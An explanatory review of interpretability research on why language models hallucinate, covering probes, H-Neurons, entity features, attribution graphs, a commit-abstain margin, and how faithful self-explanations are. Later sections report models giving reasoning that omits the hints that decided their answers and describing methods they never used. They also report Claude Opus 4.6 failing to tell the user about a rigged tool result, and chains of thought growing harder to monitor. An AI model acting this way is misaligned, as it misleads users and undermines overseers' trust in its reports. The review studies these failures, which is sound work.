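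Such probes work fairly well. Marks and Tegmark found in 2024 that a straight line through the space of activations separates true statements from false ones, according to Vaddi and Vaddi's *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026). Probes trained on simple facts also worked on more complex statements, but only when those involved similar kinds of knowledge.

An answerability probe is built the same way but with different labels, such as whether a question has an answer. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared several detectors on answerable and unanswerable questions across ten models. HaMI, which reads activations, averaged about 0.84, while a method that instead checks whether repeated answers agree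 in meaning averaged about 0.53.

A probe's good score shows that the activations contain information related to truth, but the model may not use it. The probe could be picking up how rare a name is, since models make more mistakes about obscure people. Probes have also succeeded on networks with random weights, so a good score can be unrelated to what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang showed that probes can even learn arbitrary labels (cited in Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 2026). Only intervening on the signal a probe finds can show that it helps produce false answers.

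### Neurons that predict false answers

In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that very few neurons are enough to predict when a model will answer falsely. They found them in four steps:

1. They put questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, to a model ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining.
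2. GPT-4o marked the tokens that held the actual answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".
3. For each neuron, they measured the size of its output relative to the total output of its feed-forward block. They averaged this over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.
4. They trained a probe to separate the answer tokens of wrong answers from everything else.

The probe in step 4 had an L1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons that kept a positive weight "H-Neurons". The birthday question would have qualified for the wrong-answer group if DeepSeek-V3 had kept giving wrong dates, because all ten answers have to be wrong but don't have to match.

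Across six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, H-Neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, they were about 35 of 348,160 neurons. On new TriviaQA questions, probes using only H-Neurons recognised false answers with an accuracy of 70% to 84%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes using the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 56% to 68%. On biomedical questions, accuracy was 66% to 76% with H-Neurons and 53% to 67% with random neurons.

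Gao and colleagues also asked about things that do not exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Accuracy using H-Neurons was between 72% and 97% for five of the models, but 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than both guessing and using random neurons. Gao and colleagues say the advantage of H-Neurons holds in all models and settings, but this result is an exception.

To test for causation, they multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran, and measured four kinds of behaviour:

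- accepting a false premise, for example by describing the feathers of cats
- following a misleading passage, such as one with false claims about Marie Curie
- dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it
- obeying harmful instructions

All four generally became more common as the factor rose, though not smoothly. Gemma-3-4B, for instance, gave in to doubtful users more often at first, then less often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when doing so compromises truth or safety, and that inventing an answer is one form of it.

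That idea would explain why a model supplies a date when someone asks for one. However, none of the four tests uses an ordinary question whose answer the model doesn't know. The interventions show that the neurons affect compliance, but the probe is still the only evidence linking them to invented facts.

The probes also worked on the base models, before any post-training, and post-training changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that false output starts in pretraining.

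### Does the signal carry over to other tasks?

H-Neurons don't seem to reflect one general tendency to make things up. If they did, a probe trained on trivia should also work for law or finance. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this in April 2026 on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a probe in each of six domains and tried it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 in a different one, where guessing would score 0.5. One probe trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means its rankings there were mostly backwards.

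Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature. Their choice of tasks makes that conclusion less secure than it appears from their numbers. Only the general-knowledge set, TriviaQA, asks for facts in the model's own words. In the finance task the model labels the sentiment of a sentence, and in the code task it judges whether a program has a security flaw. Vaddi and Vaddi count every wrong answer as a hallucination, even when a model calls a neutral sentence "positive", which is a classification error and involves no invention.

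The drop may therefore come partly from the change of task rather than the change of subject. The best transfer was between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both fields need structured reasoning, but it could also be because both tasks are multiple-choice.

A September 2026 replication by Cavus and colleagues used only factual question answering. Their TriviaQA probe for Gemma 3 4B scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions from web searches. Transfer from biomedical questions to TriviaQA was much worse, with a probe's score falling from 0.969 to 0.626. So the signal carries over between some sets of factual questions, but a detector still needs testing on the kind of question it will be used on.

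### Nineteen neurons with close substitutes

The same replication tested whether the selected neurons are special, using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. The L1 penalty left only two to ten neurons in each run. Detection still worked, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on web questions.

Those scores could partly reflect the probes' ability to tell answers apart from refusals. Gao and colleagues had excluded questions that the model declined to answer, but Cavus and colleagues changed the method and counted refusals as incorrect. A model that replied "I don't know" ten times out of ten would therefore have gone into the "hallucinated" group.

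The main finding is that the probe's choice of neurons is often not unique. Of the 22 neurons it selected for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some neuron it had not selected. The L1 penalty makes this hard to avoid. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the best probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. Putting all the weight on A gives a penalty of |2| + |0| = 2. The penalty is the same if the weight is all on B or split evenly, so which neuron the probe selects depends on small accidents in the data.

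Unlike an L1 penalty, a penalty on squared weights favors splitting weight between two neurons over putting it all on one, because 1² + 1² = 2 but 2² + 0² = 4. When Cavus and colleagues switched to that penalty, between none and a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones. When the L1 selection was repeated on resampled data, the resulting lists shared, on average, 45% to 69% of their combined neurons. The lists for biomedical and web questions had no neurons in common, yet each probe worked better than chance on the other's questions.

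The small set of neurons is therefore a sample from a larger group with similar activations. Several explanations fit the same evidence, a problem Méloux and colleagues illustrated with two components that copy the same input. The claim that these neurons predict false answers still holds after the replication, but the claim that they are the neurons responsible does not.

### What happens when researchers switch the neurons off

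Three teams have now intervened on H-Neurons, with different results:

| Study | Intervention | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Scale by 0 to 3 | Compliance on four tests | Generally rises with the factor |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Set to zero | Wrong answers in six domains | Up 0.19 percentage points, well within chance |
| Cavus and colleagues | Set to zero | Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA | Down from 49.6% to 47.2% |

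If these neurons produced false answers, switching them off should turn some wrong answers into correct ones or abstentions and leave the right answers alone. In the replication, accuracy instead fell by a statistically significant amount. This shows only that the neurons have some effect on the output, though Cavus and colleagues take it as confirming the original causal claim. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large as the one from suppressing the H-Neurons. Doubling the H-Neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%.

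The result could still fit the over-compliance theory if suppression made the model refuse more often, including on questions it would have got right. Refusals counted as wrong, so this measure cannot distinguish new refusals from new false answers. Suppression may also have damaged the model more generally, which Cavus and colleagues say they did not test for.

The null result from Vaddi and Vaddi is also inconclusive. If most H-Neurons have close substitutes, those substitutes may still carry the signal after the selected neurons are switched off. They also measured each neuron's contribution with a slightly different formula, so they may have selected different neurons. No one has shown that switching off H-Neurons makes a model say "I don't know" where it would have invented a fact.

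### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

There is better causal evidence about how models respond to names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each direction d is a "feature", and its coefficient a is zero for most texts. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of one direction to the activations, giving x + αd, and then continue the computation.

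They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by taking the share of unknown names on which it was active and subtracting the share of known names on which it was active. A feature active for 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.85. They then took each feature's lowest score across the four categories and picked the feature for which this was highest. To find the feature for known names, they reversed the subtraction and repeated the process.

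The "unknown" feature was active for an invented player, Wilson Brown, an invented film, "20 Angry Men", and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The "known" feature was active for LeBron James, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The best features were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names, using random features as a comparison. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to nearly 100%, and it also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals. In one case, the model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had declined to answer before steering.

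The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, which is a very large change, and the effects were weaker in larger models. A second experiment is more convincing because it removes a signal instead of adding one. Altering the weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction sharply reduced refusals, so refusals apparently depend on this direction.

The features that mark a name as "known" or "unknown" affect how the model recalls facts as well as whether it declines to answer. Certain attention heads in later layers retrieve facts from the position of the name, and they attend to that position less when the name is unfamiliar. Adding the "unknown" feature to a familiar name reduced that attention, and adding the "known" feature increased it.

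These autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training used a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. If so, the model can already recognise unfamiliar names before post-training, which only has to teach it to abstain when it encounters one.

They also found a feature in the chat model Gemma 2B that predicts errors before the answer begins, with an AUROC of 0.732 on questions that the model did answer. In ordinary text, the feature is active on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". So a sign of uncertainty was present in many cases where the model then gave a false answer.

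### Tracing the steps for one prompt

Steering experiments examine one feature at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to follow the whole chain from prompt to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained 30 million features, which people can often interpret, to replace the model's feed-forward neurons. For each prompt, they drew an "attribution graph", in which points represent active features and arrows show how one feature influences another. They then removed the weak arrows and grouped related features by hand.

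In the introductory example, the model answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". To check this path, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The same method revealed circuits that track what the model knows. A blogger's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the one for refusals. A "can't answer" pathway is active by default, as if every name were unfamiliar. A name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which switch the pathway off and let the model answer. The circuit misfires when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question, as in the review's example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher.

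This could plausibly explain the wrong birthday. Kalai's name appears on many research papers, so a model could recognise it without having learned the date. The features respond to the person, not to the specific fact requested. Ferrando and colleagues count a name as "known" after only two correct facts, so the same mismatch could occur under their definition. Neither team studied DeepSeek-V3, but anyone can run a first check by replacing Kalai's name with an invented one. If the explanation is right, the model should say "I don't know" more often.

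However, the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The replacement features reproduce the model's activations imperfectly, so each graph includes "error" points that nobody can interpret. The graphs also do not explain the attention patterns, which they take as given. People write the labels, which may reflect the researchers' concepts rather than the model's. Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model.

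### A margin between answering and abstaining

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked a more general question. If a model's activations already indicate that a question is unanswerable, why does it answer anyway? They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three kinds of question:

- questions to which nobody knows the answer (the KUQ dataset)
- questions that an accompanying passage does not answer (SQuAD 2.0)
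- questions that need several documents, one of which is missing (MuSiQue)

Each dataset also has answerable questions for comparison.

They start from the logits for the very first token of the reply. A set of 17 tokens, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), counts as the start of an abstention, and every other token counts as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

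Δ = (highest logit among answer tokens) − (highest logit among abstention tokens)

A positive margin Δ means that the model leans towards answering. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so the best answer token is e^Δ times as likely as the best abstention token. On one unanswerable KUQ question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25. Its best answer token was therefore about 26 times as likely as its best abstention token, and the model answered.

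The margin uses only the first token of a reply, but its sign matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began like an answer but did not continue as one.

The margin also helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811 and a range from 0.640 to 0.913 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Yet on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also leaned towards declining roughly 30% of the answerable ones. Pushing the models towards abstention on every question would reduce the first error but increase the second.

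### Splitting the margin into contributions

Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the margin is a sum:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here v_k is the contribution of one attention head or feed-forward block, and κ stands for a few leftover terms. A positive v_k pushes the model towards answering, and a negative one towards abstaining. The sum is exact only if we treat the model's final rescaling step as fixed, which is a standard simplification.

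In one case Nguyen and colleagues describe, someone asked Llama 3.2 3B whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve how doctors monitor multiple sclerosis. The dataset labels the question unanswerable because it is an open research problem. The model began its reply with "Yes", and the margin was +7.94. The feed-forward block in layer 19 alone contributed +8.27. Later blocks contributed negative amounts, including −2.29 in layer 21 and −2.73 in layer 27, but did not cancel it.

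The running total followed a common pattern across the models. It rose towards answering through about 80% of the layers, whether the model ended up answering or abstaining. When a model correctly declined an unanswerable question, the total then dropped steeply. When it wrongly answered one, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers and then dropped too late.

In the +3.25 example, too, contributions towards abstention came in the late layers and did not overturn what had built up earlier. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

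### Finding the circuit with gates

To find out which components matter, they gave each candidate component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. The model's own weights stay fixed, and only the gates learn:

1. Training adjusts the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, training continues with an added pressure that pushes every gate open. A component whose gate stays shut anyway counts as "abstention-promoting".
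3. Starting again from the result of step 1, the added pressure pushes every gate shut. A component whose gate stays open counts as "commitment-promoting".

Components that follow the pressure in both directions are irrelevant, and the rest form the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The circuit contained 2% to 12% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept only components that got the same label at least eight times. The circuit's contributions alone gave the margin the right sign in 88% of cases.

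The two labels are misleading because the procedure sorts components by whether they push towards answering more strongly on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not by whether they push towards answering or abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, yet it counts as "abstention-promoting". By the same rule, a component that contributes nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would count as "commitment-promoting", although its only effect is to favour abstention.

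This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. Removing the "commitment-promoting" components should have made the models abstain more. Instead, the models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of all test questions, and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components evidently include many that help a model decline when it should.

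Other interventions fit the labels better. Amplifying the "abstention-promoting" components up to threefold cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the "commitment-promoting" ones had the opposite effect. Removing the "abstention-promoting" components made the models answer more on average, but in four of the ten models more questions flipped towards abstaining than towards answering.

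The experiments show that a small set of components strongly affects whether the model answers or abstains. The running totals are the safer evidence for early commitment and late correction because they do not depend on the labels.

### A better rule for abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions v_k of the circuit's components and used it to decide when the model should abstain. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, a gain of 12.2 percentage points. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier that used an equal number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the choice of components matters. On two datasets not used in training, the average gain was 6.9 points.

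The fair comparison is with other detectors that learn from activations. One of these, HaMI, averaged about 79% on the same test, so knowledge of the circuit added about two points. Compared with the margin, accuracy rose by about 22 points on KUQ but by only 7 or 8 on the other two datasets. Questions about unsolved problems and future events are often recognisable from their wording, which may make them easier for a classifier to learn than questions whose answers are missing from a passage.

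The classifier shows that the separate contributions hold information that is lost when the model adds them up. It overrides the model from outside and does not repair the mechanism that led the model to answer.

### Why it answers, and why it gives this answer

The Commit-Abstain Circuit helps to explain why a model answers a question it should decline, which is a separate issue from why the answer is false. The reply about multiple sclerosis, "Yes, data sharing and patient engagement can improve MS monitoring", may well be true. In another case, the passage included the fact that many of the Scottish Labour party's key figures had not returned to parliament, and the question was whose key figures had returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's "did not return". The dataset labels this reply a failure to abstain, though the passage fully supports it.

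The circuit and the full margin also had opposite signs in that case. The circuit's components added up to −5.22, which favours abstaining, the correct response according to the dataset's label. The full margin was +1.37, which favours answering, so the push towards answering came from components outside the circuit.

Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their study does not cover Kalai's birthday. A similar margin could still be computed for the birthday prompt by comparing the logits of "03" and "I". Extending the method to the library summary is harder because a summary is a proper response to the article, so the first token is not a mistake. The problem begins several words later, at "estimated at", where a researcher would have to measure a margin between adding a figure and ending the sentence.

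Even a perfect account of the margin would not explain the content of the answer, because the margin uses only the best answer token, whatever it is. If the logits of "03" and "15" were swapped, Δ would be the same, but the model would favour a different date.

Research on how models retrieve correct facts comes closer to explaining the content of an answer. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) looks for "entity cells", single neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. It reports one for Barack Obama in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing and tripling that neuron's activation cut a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The same test succeeded for 131 of 200 popular entities.

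They also replaced each entity's name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and activated that entity's neuron at the X. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. A correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the other six models they tested.

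Yona and colleagues studied true answers about famous names, but their method suggests how to explain one kind of false answer. If a question about one person activates the neuron for a more famous namesake, the model might give the namesake's birthplace. A researcher could test this by suppressing that neuron and checking whether the birthplace disappears from the answer. When the model makes up a birthday it never learned, there is no comparable neuron to suppress. Researchers might find the components that make "03" a plausible day of the month, but these would presumably make "15" plausible too, and so wouldn't explain why the model chose "03".

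## Can explanations written in words be trusted?

Most people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot will ask it why it gave that answer, rather than examine its neurons or logits. The reply, called a self-explanation, is easy to read and can address the exact claim the user doubts. But the same model generates it in the same way, one token at a time, so it can be as fluent and as false as the answer it explains.

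*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) recounts how lawyers in New York filed a brief in 2023 citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Before filing, one of them had tried to check the citations by asking ChatGPT about them. It answered that one "is a real case" and that the rest were in databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

### Does a model have access to its own workings?

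Sarkar argues that a language model's explanations of its own output have a more basic problem than unreliability. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs the same next-token procedure again and produces text that suits the request. A true account of how the output came about would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind it. If the model cannot consult these while writing the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it does not let the model inspect the mechanism. Sarkar calls such an explanation an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

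The argument holds only if its "if" clause is true. A model can't look up the documents it learned from or read its own weights, so "I learned this from a faculty page" is at best an inference. But when a transformer writes a new token, its attention heads use activations computed at earlier tokens, not just the words. If features for an unfamiliar name were active at "Kalai", the model can still draw on them when it explains its answer later in the same conversation. Whether it does so has to be tested experimentally.

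Sarkar's examples of genuine explanations also include LIME and SHAP, which require only altering the input and recording how the output changes. Many self-explanations imply how the output would change if the input were altered, so researchers can test them in the same way, whatever process produced them.

### Grounds instead of mechanism

One reply to Sarkar is that people who ask "why did you say that?" often want evidence rather than a mechanism. On this view, a chatbot that offers evidence for its answer has explained it in the ordinary sense.

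Sarkar concedes much of this. People rarely mention psychology or neurology when they explain themselves, and their explanations still work. Users mostly need help deciding whether to rely on an output. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, explaining what the formula does is far more useful than explaining the model. Sarkar therefore wants chatbots to keep producing explanatory text, but with a disclaimer that they cannot explain their own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against the answer.

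The reply shows that a self-explanation can be useful without being faithful, but it doesn't make the explanation true. ChatGPT gave the lawyer grounds of a sort, which were as fictional as the cases but easy to check, since anyone with access to Westlaw could have searched for the citation. People who give grounds also commit to defending them, but a user can benefit from a checkable claim whether or not a chatbot can make that commitment.

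Both positions can be tested on the wrong birthday. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 replies that 3 July appears on Adam Kalai's university page. If a reader checks the page and finds no such date, the reply fails as grounds for the answer. It also fails as a description of the mechanism, because the model didn't open the page. When asked for grounds, the model should withdraw the date.

Now suppose the model replies, "I didn't know, so I guessed." That is very likely true, but a chatbot might write the same thing to any user who sounds doubtful. A simple check is to ask for Albert Einstein's birthday, which the model has surely memorised, and then ask why it gave that date. If it also claims to have guessed 14 March, its claims of guessing carry no information. They carry some if they appear mainly when the model's dates change from run to run. Even then, they might not come from the model's activations,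 because the model could infer from the name alone that a person is obscure.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because it is part of the input when the model writes the answer and so can affect that answer. It may still omit factors that influenced the answer.

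Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' written explanations can be trusted in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice problems preceded by worked examples, and rearranged the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A), and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. The models gave other reasons for choosing (A), and only one of 426 explanations that supported the biased answer mentioned the pattern.

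Those models were not specially trained to reason. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that were, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". Other hints put the answer in the question's metadata or in grading code. When a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the model mentioned using the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

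These results come from an intervention, which makes them better evidence than an impression that the reasoning looks suspicious. Adding the hint changed the answer, and the explanation didn't mention the hint. The exact percentages are less certain, because another model has to judge whether a chain of thought relied on the hint or only mentioned it, and the results vary by judge. The figures also describe models that are now well over a year old. Newer models still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Many of them show users only a summary of their reasoning, and that summary is also generated text, so readers are one step further from the computation.

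An explanation can also mislead by omission. Reasoning that doesn't mention the professor may contain only correct steps, so a reader who checks each one will find no error but will still be wrong about why the model chose (A).

### Describing one method and using another

A self-explanation can also describe a procedure the model never used. The clearest case comes from the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. Inside the network, one path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The two together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

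The schoolbook method gives the right result, and the model describes it correctly. The description presumably came from the many explanations of addition in the training text, whereas the skill came from training the network to predict sums. A model can evidently learn to do a task and to describe how people do it without any link between the two.

According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the same study, the researchers also gave the model a harder problem with an incorrect solution and asked it to double-check the solution. The model's written reasoning supported the solution, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from it instead of solving the problem. When the researchers left the solution out, the written reasoning described the use of a calculator, but the graph showed that the model had guessed.

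IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* says that in the case with the wrong solution, "no actual computation had taken place". That is too strong, since working backwards from a hint is a computation, though not the one the model's text describes. The calculator case is more like the birthday example, because the model had no way to get the right number but produced one anyway and described a respectable method for getting it.

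None of this shows that self-explanations are usually wrong, because the published attribution graphs are successes rather than a random sample. For one of the simpler problems Lindsey and colleagues examined, the graph and the written reasoning agreed.

### Do written explanations help predict what a model will do?

A less demanding standard is simulatability, which measures how much an explanation improves someone's ability to predict a model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June 2026, uses it to compare self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. The experiment tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage, and some questions had no answer in it. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to the second question from that model's answer to the first,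 with and without an explanation.

The attributions came from MExGen, the method that drops parts of a text and measures how the answer changes. A fixed template turned its top-ranked sentence or word into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In one version, GPT-4o-mini reworded the evidence to make it more fluent. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

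| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

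The explanations users usually get, which the model writes on request after answering, helped very little. A clumsy sentence that quoted the passage helped three to five times as much. Rewording the evidence fluently removed most of its value, which is a reason to be wary of products that turn heat maps into friendly prose.

Another part of the study weakens the case that the large gains from written reasoning show faithfulness. When the predictor used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions that would have helped predict any competent model's answers, and at most a quarter was specific to Llama.

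Some explanations may also have helped the predictor by giving away the model's answer. In one example, the question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The predictor was given reasoning that the passage does not mention that office, which nearly reveals the model's reply of "no answer". In another example, similar reasoning led the predictor to expect no answer, but the model gave a name. To check for such leaks, the researchers trained small models to imitate the larger ones, and written reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved the imitation.

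All the questions came with a passage, so the results apply more to errors like the misread library article than to errors like the birthday. They also don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Less of the reasoning is in writing

Written reasoning can explain an answer only if the model does the relevant work in writing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an Anthropic statement dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that this is becoming less common and expresses concern that reading models' outputs and reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported a similar trend, with GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

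A capable model that skips the written steps isn't being deceptive, any more than people are when they learn to do long division in their heads. But unwritten steps can't be checked for errors, and a short justification written afterward is much like the self-explanations that scored so poorly in the prediction test. Anthropic is responding by putting more effort into methods that examine activations directly.

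### Can models report their own internal states?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025 on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, provides some evidence that not everything a model writes about itself is guesswork. The researchers recorded the activations that go with a concept, such as text in capital letters. They then added this pattern to a model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported one when the researchers had injected nothing.

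The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model could not have inferred it from the words. Its report had to depend on the altered activations, which is the kind of access that Sarkar considers missing. But the model failed 80% of the time even in favourable conditions, which is a good reason not to rely on this access.

A second experiment is closer to asking a model about a strange answer. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If they had also added the "bread" pattern to its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. So the model's answer about whether it meant the word seems to have depended on its earlier activations.

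Something similar might hold for the birthday. Models have features that mark a name as unfamiliar, so a model could in principle use them when it reports that an answer was a guess. But any reason it gave for choosing 3 July would have no such basis, because the date was drawn at random.

### Training a model to put activations into words

A natural language autoencoder is trained to describe a model's activations in words, rather than relying on casual questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Nobody knows what an activation "really" encodes, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. The training instead rewards descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activation.

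The method uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model reads some text. Researchers record its activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. In place of one token's embedding, the prompt contains h. The verbaliser writes four or five short snippets of text, z.
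3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied h, reads z and nothing else. It outputs its best estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. The training software computes the squared distance between h and ĥ. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

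FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for a method that always guesses the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If the mean squared error is 0.2 and the variance of the activations is 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

Training from scratch doesn't work, because a model that has never received an activation as an input writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model might be attending to at the end of each. Training the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these guesses first gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

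### What the descriptions have revealed

In one of their cases, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model correctly answered 491 but did not mention the discrepancy, which gave the user a misleading account of what the tool had returned.

The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. Attribution graphs supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and outweighed the feature for the tool's 92. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

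In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

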